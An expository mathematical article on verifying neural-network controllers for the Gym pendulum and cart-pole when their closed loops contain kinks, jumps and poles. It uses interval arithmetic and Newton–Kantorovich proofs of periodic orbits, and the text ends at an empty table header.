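# Verifying neural-network controllers that contain non-smooth operations

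## Closed loops, fixed points and what the proofs assume

A neural-network controller takes the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and computes the next action, such as a torque at the pivot. Engineers usually train the network in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts it towards higher scores, and then report its average score over many runs. That average does not guarantee how the controller will behave in untested runs. A computer-assisted proof can guarantee some properties for every state in a region. In such a proof, a program computes with guaranteed error bounds and uses them to check the hypotheses of a theorem.

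Most of the convenient theorems apply to smooth functions, but most neural-network controllers are not smooth. Their most common building block, the ReLU unit, computes max(0, z), which has a corner at zero. Simulators add more corners wherever they cap values that grow too large.

### One map from each state to the next

A simulator starts from a differential equation s′ = f(s, a), which gives the rate of change of the state s under the action a. A computer cannot follow the equation continuously, so the simulator advances in steps of some length h. The simplest recipe, explicit Euler, is

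s⁺ = s + h·f(s, a),

where s⁺ stands for the state one step later. The controller is a function too, a = π(s). Put it into the formula and the action drops out, which leaves a single map from the present state to the next:

s⁺ = g(s), with g(s) = s + h·f(s, π(s)).

This map g is the closed loop, and everything that follows is about it.

For a concrete case, take the pendulum from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test problems for reinforcement learning. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied several controllers for it. The angle θ is zero when the pendulum stands upright, ω is its angular speed, and with Gym's constants and h = 0.05 one step reads

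ω⁺ = clip(ω + 0.75·sin θ + 0.15·clip(a)), θ⁺ = θ + 0.05·ω⁺.

Here "clip" replaces a value outside a permitted range with the nearest limit. The limits are −2 and 2 for the torque a, and −8 and 8 for the speed. The angle update uses the new speed rather than the old one, which makes the method semi-implicit Euler.

The step size and integration method are part of g and can matter greatly. In *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis*, Rychlik (2026) takes a two-variable system whose origin attracts nearby states and simulates it with Heun's method, a refinement of Euler's, at h = 0.1. Along one axis, the simulated map multiplies small errors by 2.5 at every step, while the differential equation would shrink them. The simulation settles into a cycle of four states, at about 4.61, 7.21, 3.97 and 6.97 on that axis, which the differential equation does not have. Substituting these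 values into Rychlik's formula confirms the cycle. The accompanying program is weaker evidence that the run from (1, 1) ends up there, since it counts a box of states as captured after testing only one edge and a midpoint of the box. But the cycle's existence is enough to show that discretization can change the system's behavior. Because the scores come from the discrete map, a proof that explains them must be about that map at a stated step size. Such a proof would not settle whether a physical pendulum behaves the same way.

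### States that never reach the target

A fixed point of g is a state x with g(x) = x, so a closed loop that reaches x stays there. A periodic orbit is a sequence of states that the closed loop repeats. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025) defines a point of period p as one that returns to itself after p applications of the map, visiting p different states. Such a point is stable if states that start close enough to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if those states also converge to it, and unstable if it is not stable.

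The designer of a pendulum controller wants one particular fixed point, upright and at rest. Any other is a failure. One of the controllers in Cyranka and colleagues' comparison is a short formula,

a = −((1.30·ω + 4.18·sin θ)·cos θ + 0.36·sin θ) / 0.52,

and it gives zero torque when the pendulum hangs straight down at rest. Gravity gives zero there as well, so hanging is a fixed point of the closed loop. It is an unstable one (by a short calculation from the formula, a small disturbance grows by about 17% a step), so a real run soon leaves it. The periodic orbits are a worse problem. Cyranka and colleagues proved that this controller has one on the very simulator used to train it, and they describe the orbits they prove as stable, so nearby runs do not escape. Every step on the orbit costs at least 0.18 points, and the total sinks without limit.

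This permanent failure is hard to see in the average score, because the average mixes starts that reach the target with starts that do not, and every run stops after 200 steps. Over 100 runs, the formula scored −207 on average with a standard deviation of 183, somewhat worse than the −149 and 86 of a large neural network trained on the same task.

The contrast is starker for another formula, which Cyranka and colleagues took from earlier work by Landajuela and others. On the training simulator it averaged −150, almost the same as the large network. With explicit Euler at the same step size it fell to −703, while the network scored −138. The proof established a periodic orbit of 28 steps in which the pendulum makes one full turn and begins again. Cyranka and colleagues suggest that average score is uncorrelated with the presence of such orbits. A handful of controllers is too few to establish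 that, but one counterexample is enough to show that a good average does not rule them out.

A cycle is not always a failure. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that recurrent controllers, which carry an internal memory from step to step, settle into stable cycles as a normal result of learning and return to them quickly after a disturbance. Cyranka and colleagues also proved periodic orbits for a large network that balances a pole on a cart, but these orbits are small wobbles with an average penalty close to the best possible value. They therefore call an orbit persistent only if it stays more than a chosen distance ε from the target at every step, so how much a proved orbit matters depends heavily on ε.

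### A controller with one neuron

The pendulum is awkward to compute by hand, so a smaller closed loop will serve as the running example:

x⁺ = 0.5x + c − 1.2·max(0, x − 1).

The state x is a single number. Without control, the system halves x at each step and adds a constant c. The controller is a single ReLU neuron that has no effect when x is below 1 and subtracts 1.2(x − 1) when x is above 1. The closed-loop map therefore has slope 0.5 below x = 1 and slope 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 above it, with a kink at x = 1, where the map is continuous but its slope changes abruptly.

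With c = 1, the uncontrolled system would rest at x = 2. The controller lowers this fixed point to x = 2.2/1.7 ≈ 1.294, since the map above the kink is 2.2 − 0.7x. This is well away from the kink. With c = 0.5, the fixed point is x = 1, exactly on the kink. That makes only the proof harder, as the system behaves normally and simulated runs converge just as they do for c = 1.

### Continuous, Lipschitz, continuously differentiable

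A function is continuous if the change in its output can be made as small as one likes by making the change in its input small enough. A thermostat rule that switches a heater fully on below 19 degrees is not continuous, because the output jumps at the threshold.

A function g is Lipschitz on a region if there is a number L such that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y in the region. Any such L is called a Lipschitz constant, and it limits how much g can stretch distances. The square root is continuous on [0, 1] but not Lipschitz. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 changes its value by 0.01, which is a hundred times the step, and this ratio grows without bound as the step from 0 shrinks.

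A function is continuously differentiable, or C1, if it has a derivative everywhere in the region and that derivative is continuous. ReLU is Lipschitz but not C1. It never increases the distance between two points, so L = 1 works, but its slope changes from 0 to 1 at zero, so it has no derivative there. On a closed, bounded interval or box, every C1 function is Lipschitz and every Lipschitz function is continuous. The running example is Lipschitz with L = 0.7, the steeper of its two slopes, and fails to be C1 at exactly one point.

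When the state has several coordinates, the Jacobian replaces the slope. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For the Gym pendulum with zero torque and the speed inside its limits, the Jacobian of the map from (θ, ω) to (θ⁺, ω⁺) has rows (1 + 0.0375·cos θ, 0.05) and (0.75·cos θ, 1). In the upright position its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors in certain directions, are about 1.21 and 0.82. A fixed point is asymptotically stable if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and unstable if any is larger than 1. The upright position is therefore unstable, and without control the pendulum falls over, with its error growing by about a fifth at each step. For a periodic orbit, the same test applies to the product of the Jacobians along the orbit.

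### Computing with intervals

A program cannot test a Lipschitz bound at infinitely many points one by one, but interval arithmetic can cover them all by computing with ranges. If x lies in [0, 1], then 0.5x lies in [0, 0.5] and 0.5x + 1 lies in [1, 1.5], so two operations cover every x in the range. Because a computer cannot store some numbers, such as 0.1, exactly in binary, the program rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up. The computed interval may be too wide, but it contains every possible value. With several coordinates, the intervals for each coordinate together form a box.

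Interval arithmetic can return bounds wider than the true range because it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic computes the bounds as 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 and returns [−1, 1]. The result therefore depends on how the formula is written. ENS Lyon's *Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2025), a set of lecture slides, evaluates x² − x + 1 on [−2, 1] in three equivalent forms and gets [0, 7], [−2, 7] and [0.75, 7]. The last is exact, and it comes from the form in which x appears only once.

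The same thing happens in the running example with c = 1. Suppose one wants to show that the map sends the interval [1.2, 1.4] into itself. It does: on this interval the map is 2.2 − 0.7x, and the true range is [1.22, 1.36]. But the formula as first written contains x twice, and interval arithmetic gives

[0.6, 0.7] + 1 − 1.2·[0.2, 0.4] = [1.12, 1.46],

which sticks out at both ends. The check fails although the statement is true. Rewriting the formula cures it. So does cutting the interval into pieces and evaluating each separately, a technique that GNU Octave's *Introduction to Interval Arithmetic* calls "mincing". Eight equal pieces bring the combined result down to [1.2075, 1.3725], which fits. The excess shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces, but in a box with many coordinates the number of pieces grows very quickly. A failed interval check therefore does not refute anything;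 it may only mean that the intervals were too wide.

### The contraction theorem

Most of the existence proofs in this field use Stefan Banach's contraction theorem. If g maps a closed region K into itself and has a Lipschitz constant q smaller than 1 on K, then g has exactly one fixed point in K, and repeated application of g converges to it from any starting point in K.

Applying g repeatedly from any point x₀ in K gives a sequence x₁, x₂ and so on. Each step is at most q times as long as the one before, so the step from xₙ to xₙ₊₁ has length at most qⁿ·|x₁ − x₀|. Because q < 1, these bounds form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the sequence converges to some point x*. Because K is closed, x* belongs to it, and because g is continuous, g(x*) = x*. There cannot be a second fixed point y, since g would have to bring x* and y closer together while leaving both where they are. Summing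 these bounds from the nth term onward shows that the distance from xₙ to x* is at most qⁿ·|x₁ − x₀|/(1 − q).

In the running example, q = 0.7 on the whole line for every c. With c = 1 and a start at 0, the next states are 1, 1.5, 1.15, 1.395, 1.2235 and so on, which alternate around 1.294 and converge to it. The theorem also covers c = 0.5. It does not require differentiability, so it still holds when the fixed point is at a kink.

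Many closed loops do not shrink distances as this one does. A map can stretch distances in one direction while it shrinks them in another, and near an unstable orbit, applying g repeatedly leads away from the solution. Unstable orbits are common. For the logistic map x⁺ = μx(1 − x), a textbook model of population growth, Alonso Mozo and colleagues proved that 9,278 periodic orbits exist for various values of μ, and 8,906 of them were unstable.

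### From fixed points to zeros

The usual way out is to restate the problem. A fixed point of g is a zero of

G(x) = x − g(x),

and mathematicians have good tools for finding zeros, Newton's method above all. Periodic orbits fit the same mould. Instead of composing g with itself p times, which quickly produces unmanageable formulas, one treats all p states as unknowns and stacks the p equations that say each state is the image of the one before. A zero of the stacked system is a periodic orbit, provided that the p states are different; otherwise it is an orbit of shorter period, or a fixed point.

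One can use G to build a Newton-like map that is a contraction near the solution even where g is not. The proof then applies Banach's theorem to this map. But the standard Newton-type theorems, including those in Cyranka et al. and Alonso Mozo et al., also require a C1 map, which is a problem when the controller contains non-smooth operations.

In the running example, G has slope 0.5 below x = 1 and 1.7 above. When c = 1, the zero lies about 0.294 from the kink, so G is C1 within any smaller radius of the zero and a Newton-type proof can be used there. When c = 0.5, the zero is at the kink, where G has no derivative. The theorem's hypothesis therefore fails on every neighbourhood of the zero, even though the fixed point exists, is unique and every run converges to it.

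## Which operations break smoothness, and how badly

The running example contains one ReLU, and the position of its kink is easy to see from the formula. A real closed loop can contain hundreds of non-smooth operations, spread over the controller, the simulator and the code that computes observations and rewards. A proof about such a loop has to start with a list of these operations.

Besides kinks, these operations can produce jumps, where the value itself changes abruptly, and poles, where a formula divides by zero and has no finite value.

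| Operation | Where it occurs | Failure | What remains true there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, absolute value, max, min | Network layers, reward code | Kink | Continuous and Lipschitz, smooth on each side |
| Clipping, dead zones, rate limits | Torque and speed limits in the simulator, safety limits in the controller | Kink at each limit | Continuous and Lipschitz, smooth on each side |
| If-then rules, thresholds, relays | Hand-written or distilled controllers, tests that end an episode | Jump, unless the branches agree at the threshold | Each branch keeps its own smoothness |
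| Choice of the highest-scoring action, decision trees | Controllers with a fixed menu of actions | Jump at a tie or a split | Usually constant on each side |
| Angle wrapping | Observation and reward code | Jump of 2π | Slope 1 on each side; sine and cosine of the angle do not change |
| Rounding | Sensor models, deployed controllers | Jump of one rounding step | Error of at most half a step |
| Division | Distilled formulas, equations of motion | Pole where the denominator is zero | Smooth wherever the denominator is not zero |
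| Square root, inverse cosine | Distances and angles in reward code | Infinite slope at the end of the range | Continuous, but not Lipschitz |

For models built in Simulink, a widely used simulation program, much of the list of non-smooth operations already exists. MathWorks' *Zero-Crossing Detection* lists the building blocks that switch and the number of switches in each: one for an absolute value, two for a saturation, and three for an integrator with a limited output. This list is only a starting point for a proof, because it omits division and rounding and doesn't separate operations with a kink, such as the absolute value, from those with a jump, such as the sign function.

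### Kinks

One can write all the common kinks with the absolute value. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) expresses the larger of two numbers as their average plus half the distance between them. For ReLU, where one of the two numbers is zero, this gives

max(x, 0) = (x + |x|)/2.

Clipping a to [−2, 2] can be written as (|a + 2| − |a − 2|)/2, which has a kink at each limit. A rate limit stops a command from changing by more than r in one step. If the previous command is u and the controller outputs v, the new command is u⁺ = u + clip(v − u), where clip limits the difference to [−r, r]. The rate limit also adds u to the state, because the next step depends on it.

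The expressions inside the absolute values show where a kink can occur. In *Solving piecewise linear equations in abs-normal form* (2017) they have the name "switching variables", and their numbering follows the order of evaluation, so that each depends only on the inputs and on the absolute values of earlier ones. The running example has a single switching variable, z = x − 1, and reads

x⁺ = −0.1x + c + 0.6 − 0.6·|z|.

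A map that is affine (linear plus a constant) on each of finitely many pieces, and continuous across them, always has such a form:

z = p + Zx + L|z|, y = q + Jx + Y|z|.

*New complementarity formulations for root-finding and optimization of piecewise-affine functions* (2025) starts from these four matrices and two vectors. The matrix L has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, which means each z depends only on earlier ones. A network with layers of 400 and 300 ReLU units, the widths in Cyranka and colleagues' cart-pole controller, has 700 switching variables. The states where z = 0 form a flat surface for a unit in the first layer. For a unit in the second layer, they form a surface that can bend wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's surface.

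In *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2020) define a class of continuous functions that includes ReLU networks. At every point, a function in this class agrees with one of finitely many formulas built from arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, and inequalities between such formulas determine which one applies. Sums, products and compositions of these functions are also in the class. However many kinks a function in the class has, it is Lipschitz near each point and has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere.

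"Almost everywhere" means that a randomly chosen state has probability zero of lying on a kink. A proof may still have to handle kinks, because it works with boxes of states, and a box can straddle a kink even if its midpoint is far from it. The states of interest also aren't random. Clipping sends whole regions of states onto its limits, and in the running example with c = 0.5, every run converges to the kink.

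### Jumps

An if-then rule can produce a jump, a kink or neither, depending on whether its two branches agree in value and slope at the threshold. *Automatic Differentiation of Conditional Branches in an Operator Overloading Context* (Kearfott, 1996) gives an example of a kink and an example of a jump. The function max(2 − x², x²) has a kink at x = 1, where both branches equal 1 but the slope changes from −2 to 2. Kearfott uses the interval [−2, 2] as the derivative there. The function that equals −2x when x² < 1 and 2x otherwise jumps from −2 to 2 at x = 1.

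Controllers can contain such rules too. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) describes a search for short programs that imitate a pendulum controller. The search recovered an if-expression that switches between swinging up and balancing. The output of such a controller jumps at the switch unless the two modes give the same torque there. The output also jumps in a controller that scores several actions and takes the best. The highest score is a continuous function of the state if the individual scores are, but the action with the highest score changes abruptly at a tie.

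Jumps are worse than kinks because they can remove the fixed point altogether. Take a thermostat-like rule,

x⁺ = 0.5x + 1 if x < 1, and x⁺ = 0.5x otherwise.

This map sends the interval [0.5, 1.5] into itself. A continuous map that does so must have a fixed point in the interval, but this one jumps at the threshold and has none. The first branch's fixed point would be x = 2 and the second's would be x = 0, and each is on the wrong side of the threshold for its branch. Runs from the interval end up alternating between 2/3 and 4/3. Both states are 1/3 away from the threshold, so the map is affine around each of them, and a theorem for smooth maps can still prove that the periodic orbit exists.

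Angle wrapping does not introduce a jump into the pendulum's closed loop. Wrapping subtracts full turns until the angle lies between −π and π, so the wrapped angle jumps by 2π when the pendulum passes the bottom. *pendulum step numba*, an implementation of the simulator step, uses the wrapped angle only in the cost, where it is squared. Since (−π)² = π², the cost is continuous at the bottom but has a kink, with its slope changing from 2π to −2π. The controller receives the sine and cosine of the angle, as Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documents, and wrapping changes neither. If a designer gave the controller the wrapped angle instead, the jump would generally enter the closed loop.

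### Poles

A division is harmless if its denominator cannot reach zero, and a short calculation often settles the matter. Six of the pendulum formulas that Cyranka and colleagues distilled from a network divide by an expression in the state. One of them has the denominator −0.014ω² − 0.207, which never rises above −0.207. Similar calculations clear four of the other five. The last one divides by

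−0.085·ω·(sin θ/0.168 + 0.993·ω) − 0.754.

With these coefficients, the denominator reaches zero at some states near θ = π/2 and ω = −3. But Cyranka and colleagues print the coefficients to only three decimals, and the missing digits could remove the zeros, so the full coefficients are needed to determine whether this controller has a pole.

The simulator needs the same check. The cart-pole equations in their appendix have the denominator 4(m_p + m_c)l − 3(m_p + l)cos²θ, where m_p and m_c are the masses of the pole and the cart and l is the length of the pole. With their constants this is 2.4 − 3.3·cos²θ, which is zero when the pole leans about 31 degrees from upright. Adding a mass to a length makes no physical sense, so m_p + l is presumably a misprint for m_p·l. With that correction, the denominator is 2.4 − 0.9·cos²θ, which is always at least 1.5. A prover should therefore take the denominators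 from the code, not the article.

### Sums and chains of operations

Kinks can cancel when operations are added or chained. *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) gives the example ReLU(x²), which equals x² because x² is never negative. Bolte and Pauwels subtract ReLU(t) from ReLU(−t) + t, an expression that equals ReLU(t) for every t. The difference is zero everywhere, and therefore smooth, although its program contains two ReLUs that both switch at t = 0.

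TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, nevertheless returns a slope of 1 for this difference at t = 0. It differentiates the program operation by operation and, like PyTorch, assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at zero instead of stopping with an error, according to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020). A library can therefore return a slope where the derivative does not exist. The closed loop may also have no kink even when one of its operations does.

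The pendulum's reward has a similar problem. Cyranka and colleagues write the wrapped angle as arccos(cos θ) and then square it. Near the upright position, θ = 0, the result is θ², which is smooth. But at θ = 0 the chain rule multiplies the derivative of arccos at 1, which is infinite, by sin 0, which is zero. A program that applies the rule mechanically can therefore fail at the state the designer cares about most.

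Composing several steps can also add kinks. In the running example with c = 1, the one-step map has a kink at x = 1. The two-step map has kinks at 0, 1 and about 1.71, because a run that starts at 0 or about 1.71 lands on x = 1 after the first step. The three-step map has five kinks. This is another reason to treat all the states of a periodic orbit as separate unknowns, because each equation then contains only the kinks of a single step.

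Clipping has a kink only where the value before clipping is exactly at a limit. Clipping leaves a value strictly inside the limits unchanged, and for a value strictly outside them, the output is constant and its slope is zero.

The pendulum simulator first clips the torque, then computes the new speed and clips that (PyTorch's version of the step uses the same order). Suppose the pendulum passes the bottom, where gravity has no turning effect, with the full torque of 2. The new speed before clipping is ω + 0.3, so the kink is at ω = 7.7, where this sum equals the limit of 8. At ω = 8 the sum is 8.3, and a small change in ω still gives a new speed of 8, so this state is not on the kink. A speed of exactly 8.0 on one of the orbits that Cyranka and colleagues proved to exist is therefore not in itself an obstacle.

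A saturated clip also hides non-smooth operations that come before it. If the torque before clipping stays below −2 throughout a box, the controller applies −2 throughout the box, whatever its ReLU units do. A jump from −5 to −3 disappears too, because both values are clipped to −2. Clipping can even almost remove a pole. Since 1/x² grows towards +∞ on both sides of zero, clipping it to [−2, 2] gives 2 everywhere near zero except at x = 0, where it has no value. But 1/x goes to −∞ on one side of zero and +∞ on the other, so clipping turns its pole into a jump from −2 to 2.

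### A division followed by a clip

The controller with the best average among the short pendulum formulas discussed earlier has a pole of this second type. It comes from *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), in which Landajuela and others searched directly for controllers short enough for people to read:

a = −7.08·sin θ − (13.39·sin θ + 3.12·ω)/cos θ + 0.27,

clipped to [−2, 2]. The denominator is zero when the pendulum is horizontal, at θ = π/2 and θ = −π/2.

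When the pendulum is at rest (ω = 0), the torque falls steeply as θ increases from the upright position. It reaches −2 at θ ≈ 0.11, about 6 degrees, where clipping produces a kink. The clipped torque then stays at −2 until the pendulum is horizontal, while the unclipped formula tends to −∞. Just past θ = π/2, the cosine is negative and the formula decreases from +∞, so the clipped torque jumps from −2 to 2. It stays at 2 until another kink at θ ≈ 2.88, shortly before the pendulum hangs straight down.

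Clipping removes the infinite values but leaves a jump in torque from −2 to 2 at the horizontal angle. With a step of 0.05, gravity adds 0.75 to the velocity there, and the torque adds −0.3 just below that angle and 0.3 just above it. The next velocity therefore jumps by 0.6, from 0.45 to 1.05.

The semi-implicit scheme uses the new velocity to compute the next angle, so the angle also jumps, by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, which does not happen in the explicit scheme.

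Two states on either side of θ = π/2 can be arbitrarily close together while their successors differ by 0.6, so no Lipschitz constant exists for a box that contains both sides. Spot checks of the derivative would not reveal this, because the clipped torque has slope zero just before and just after the jump. An ordinary simulation is also unlikely to stop with a division by zero, because the double-precision number closest to π/2 has a cosine of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ rather than zero.

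There is one more complication on the line θ = π/2. At ω = −13.39/3.12 ≈ −4.29 the numerator vanishes as well, and the formula reads 0/0. Write θ = π/2 + δ and ω = −4.29 + η, with δ and η small. To a good approximation, the torque before clipping is

a ≈ −6.81 + 3.12·η/δ.

If only the angle varies (η = 0), the torque tends to −6.81 from both sides, which clips to −2, so assigning the value −2 at the point would make the controller continuous along this line. But along η = 2δ the limit is −0.57, and along η = 3δ it is 2.55, which clips to 2. Every torque between −2 and 2 occurs arbitrarily close to the point, so no single value there would make the controller continuous. The jump also changes direction at this point. As θ increases through π/2, the torque goes from −2 to 2 for speeds above −4.29, and from 2 to −2 for speeds below.

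### What to settle for each operation

For each operation in the inventory, the prover has to check whether the states of interest can reach a place where it isn't smooth. If they can, the consequences depend on the intended proof. A Newton-type theorem requires that none of these failures occur in its box, while the contraction theorem still applies when the map has kinks. Continuity is enough to show that a fixed point exists in an interval that the map sends into itself. A bound on the reward doesn't require even continuity, because an interval that contains both sides of a jump is a valid enclosure, though a wide one.

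The answers can differ for the same controller. The constant 0.27 in Landajuela's formula causes the controller to hold the pendulum about one degree from upright, with a torque of about −0.09. The torque cannot reach a limit while the angle and speed each stay within 0.08 of their values at this state, and the speed limit and the pole are much further away. A proof about this fixed point can therefore treat the closed loop as smooth inside that box.

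A periodic orbit in which the pendulum turns full circle has to pass both horizontal positions, but it moves in discrete steps. At a speed of 4, one step covers 0.2 radians, so the orbit can cross θ = π/2 without having a state there. The box around each of its states has to be checked to see whether it avoids the jump and the kinks. A claim about all starting angles, however, has to include θ = π/2, where the closed loop is discontinuous, so the proof must treat the two sides separately.

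## Proving a periodic orbit with a theorem for smooth maps

Proving that a periodic orbit exists requires a box around each of its states in which the closed loop is smooth, and a theorem that establishes existence from a few computed numbers. Cyranka and colleagues automated the whole procedure for the pendulum and the cart-pole. To their knowledge, their cart-pole result was the first proof of a periodic orbit for a deep network controller.

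### Finding a candidate

The proof starts from a good guess, which ordinary floating-point simulation can supply. Cyranka and colleagues look for bad runs with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that samples starting states, keeps the worst ones and samples again around them. For the pendulum, the worst starting states are those that give the lowest total reward over a fixed-length episode.

The cart-pole needs a different measure because its reward depends only on the pole's angle. One of the distilled formulas holds the pole upright while the cart accelerates off the track. Cyranka and colleagues therefore add half the squared speeds of the cart and the pole to the penalty and switch off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves the track.

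Next, Newton's method takes a stretch of the bad run that nearly closes on itself and adjusts its states until it closes to within rounding error. Near an isolated solution, it roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each iteration. Alonso Mozo and colleagues point out that slower convergence is a sign that the proof may fail.

If Newton's method finds no orbit, the program can instead simulate the run in interval arithmetic, starting from a very thin box of states. This can prove a weaker result, that the run stays away from the target, but only for a finite number of steps, such as 1,000. The simulation does not require smoothness, because interval arithmetic can enclose both sides of a kink.

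### One system for the whole orbit

Suppose the candidate has m states x₀, …, xₘ₋₁ and makes j full turns before it repeats. It is a periodic orbit if

x₁ − g(x₀) = 0, x₂ − g(x₁) = 0, …, xₘ₋₁ − g(xₘ₋₂) = 0,

and, to close the loop,

x₀ + (2πj, 0) − g(xₘ₋₁) = 0.

The last equation adds j full turns to the angle and nothing to the speed. The left-hand sides together form one vector G(X), where X lists all m states, and the orbit is a zero of G. (The article numbers the states from 0 to m, which is one too many for a period of m.) A pendulum orbit of 28 steps gives 56 equations in 56 unknowns. The longest orbit that Cyranka and colleagues proved has 1,870 steps, so it has 3,740 unknowns.

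When j = 1, the zero cannot represent a shorter orbit repeated several times, because each repetition would have to make the same whole number of turns. When j = 0, as for a small wobble, one has to check that the states differ. Alonso Mozo and colleagues do this by showing that the boxes around the states do not overlap.

### The theorem and its three bounds

Let x̄ be the numerical candidate, with all its states in one vector, and let DG be the Jacobian of G. The proof uses a fixed matrix A that approximates the inverse of DG(x̄), and studies the map

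T(x) = x − A·G(x).

This is Newton's method with the matrix frozen. Distances are in the max norm, the largest difference in any coordinate, and the matching norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The prover chooses a radius r* and computes three upper bounds:

- Y for ‖A·G(x̄)‖,
- Z0 for ‖I − A·DG(x̄)‖, where I is the identity matrix,
- Z2 for ‖A·(DG(x) − DG(x̄))‖ over all x within r* of x̄.

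If G is continuously differentiable there, Z0 + Z2 < 1 and Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2) ≤ r*, then G has exactly one zero within r* of x̄, and that zero is within Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2) of x̄. This is a Newton–Kantorovich theorem, known in this form as the radii polynomial theorem.

Y is the length of the first Newton step from x̄, which is roughly the candidate's error. Z0 measures how far A is from the true inverse, and is usually close to rounding error. Z2 measures how much the Jacobian changes inside the box, so it is zero when G is affine there.

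The conclusion follows from Banach's contraction theorem. The Jacobian of T is I − A·DG(x), whose norm in the box is at most Z0 + Z2, so T shrinks distances to at most Z0 + Z2 times their original size. T moves x̄ by at most Y, so it sends a point at distance r from x̄ to a point at most Y + (Z0 + Z2)·r away from x̄. This bound is at most r exactly when r ≥ Y/(1 − Z0 − Z2). T therefore maps the ball of that radius into itself and has one fixed point in it, where A·G(x) = 0. Since ‖I − A·DG(x̄)‖ < 1, the matrix A is invertible, so G(x) = 0.

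A can come from ordinary floating-point code, because an inaccurate A only makes Z0 larger. The three bounds themselves need interval arithmetic.

### Where the proof uses smoothness

The mean value inequality is used to show that T shrinks distances when its Jacobian is small. Hénot and Takayasu (2026) write out this step in *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Dynamical Systems* for a version of the theorem that merges Z0 and Z2 into a single bound Z. The difference T(x) − T(y) equals the average of the Jacobian of T along the segment from y to x, multiplied by x − y. If T jumps on that segment, the equality fails because the jump changes the value of T but isn't included in the Jacobian.

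The thermostat-like rule from earlier has no fixed point, but applying the theorem without checking that G is C1 would appear to prove that it has one. Its G has slope 0.5 on both sides of the threshold at x = 1. Take x̄ = 1, A = 2 and r* = 1.5. Then G(1) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and Y = 1, and a program that differentiates only the branch it executes finds Z0 = Z2 = 0. All the inequalities hold, so the theorem would place a fixed point within 1 of x̄. The arithmetic is correct, but the theorem does not apply because G is not C1 at the threshold.

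A kink is a less serious problem, and some theorems allow one, but this theorem does not. Inspection is not a realistic way to check the hypothesis for a real closed loop, because G contains every ReLU unit, clip and division in the controller and the simulator, once for each step of the orbit.

Cyranka and colleagues wrote the one-step map g so that Julia, their prover's programming language, stops with an error whenever an interval input contains a point where g is undefined or not smooth. They then evaluate G on the whole box of radius r* around the candidate. If this finishes without an error, G is smooth throughout the box, and they use the same box to compute Z2. They usually start with r* = 10⁻⁴ and reduce it if the check fails or Z2 is too large.

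If the programmer has covered every operation, the map is smooth on any box that passes the smoothness check. A box can fail even though the map is smooth there, if the intervals are too wide or the kinks cancel, as in ReLU(x²) = x².

### The proof for one neuron

The one-neuron closed loop with c = 1 needs only a few lines. Above the kink at x = 1, the map is 2.2 − 0.7x, so

G(x) = 1.7x − 2.2.

With x̄ = 1.294 and A = 1/1.7, we get G(x̄) = −0.0002 and Y ≈ 0.00012. The slope of G at x̄ is exactly 1.7, so Z0 = 0 apart from rounding. The slope stays 1.7 as long as the box does not reach the kink, so Z2 = 0 for every r* below 0.294.

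The theorem therefore applies for every r* between 0.00012 and 0.294. The smallest value locates the fixed point to within 0.00012, and the largest proves that it is the only fixed point between about 1 and 1.588. At r* = 0.3, the box extends down to 0.994 and the proof fails at the smoothness check.

The distance from the fixed point to the kink is (c − 0.5)/1.7, which shrinks as c approaches 0.5. At c = 0.5000017 it is one millionth, and a candidate with three decimals no longer works, because the box must be large enough to contain the candidate's error and small enough to miss the kink. The proof succeeds again with 16 digits. At c = 0.5 the fixed point is on the kink, so the proof fails however many digits the candidate has.

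### How large the box can be

In this example only the kink limits r* from above, because the Jacobian is constant on each side. Usually the Jacobian also varies, so Z2 grows with the box, as in the first example in Alonso Mozo and colleagues' guide. That example is the logistic map with μ = 3.2, which has a cycle of two states that they first round to 0.51 and 0.79. They use a different norm, but in the max norm their example gives Y ≈ 0.0095 and Z2 ≈ 20.7·r*.

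At r* = 0.01, Y/(1 − Z2) is about 0.012, so the box is too small. At r* = 0.02 it is about 0.016, and the proof succeeds. At r* = 0.04 it is 0.056, and the box is too large because the Jacobian varies too much inside it. Computing the candidate to more digits lowers Y and widens the range of radii that work.

Hénot and Takayasu compute Y first and then set the radius to about ten times Y, which avoids guessing. The proof then succeeds whenever Z is at most 0.9. In their first example Y is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the radius is below 10⁻¹⁵. Their system is smooth and has no kinks to avoid, but the rule suits non-smooth controllers well because it produces nearly the smallest box that can work. The drawback is that the theorem excludes other solutions only in a smaller region.

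How often a box meets a kink depends on the network, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose the controller has 700 ReLU units and the orbit has 100 steps, so G contains 70,000 ReLU evaluations. Each ReLU has its kink where its input z is zero. Assume that the values of z are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and that a box of radius r* makes each z uncertain by s·r* in either direction. The chance that the box meets the kink in a given evaluation is then about 0.8·s·r*.

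With s = 1 for every unit, a box with r* = 10⁻⁴ meets 5.6 kinks on average. Interval arithmetic increases this number because it makes s larger in the second layer. If each of the 400 first-layer outputs is uncertain by r* and every weight has size 0.05, the computed uncertainty of z is 20·r*, so s = 20 is plausible for the 300 second-layer units.

*Illustration: kinks in the box, and the chance of a box without any, for 70,000 ReLU evaluations*

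| r* | Average number, s = 1 | Chance of none | Average number, s = 20 in second layer | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
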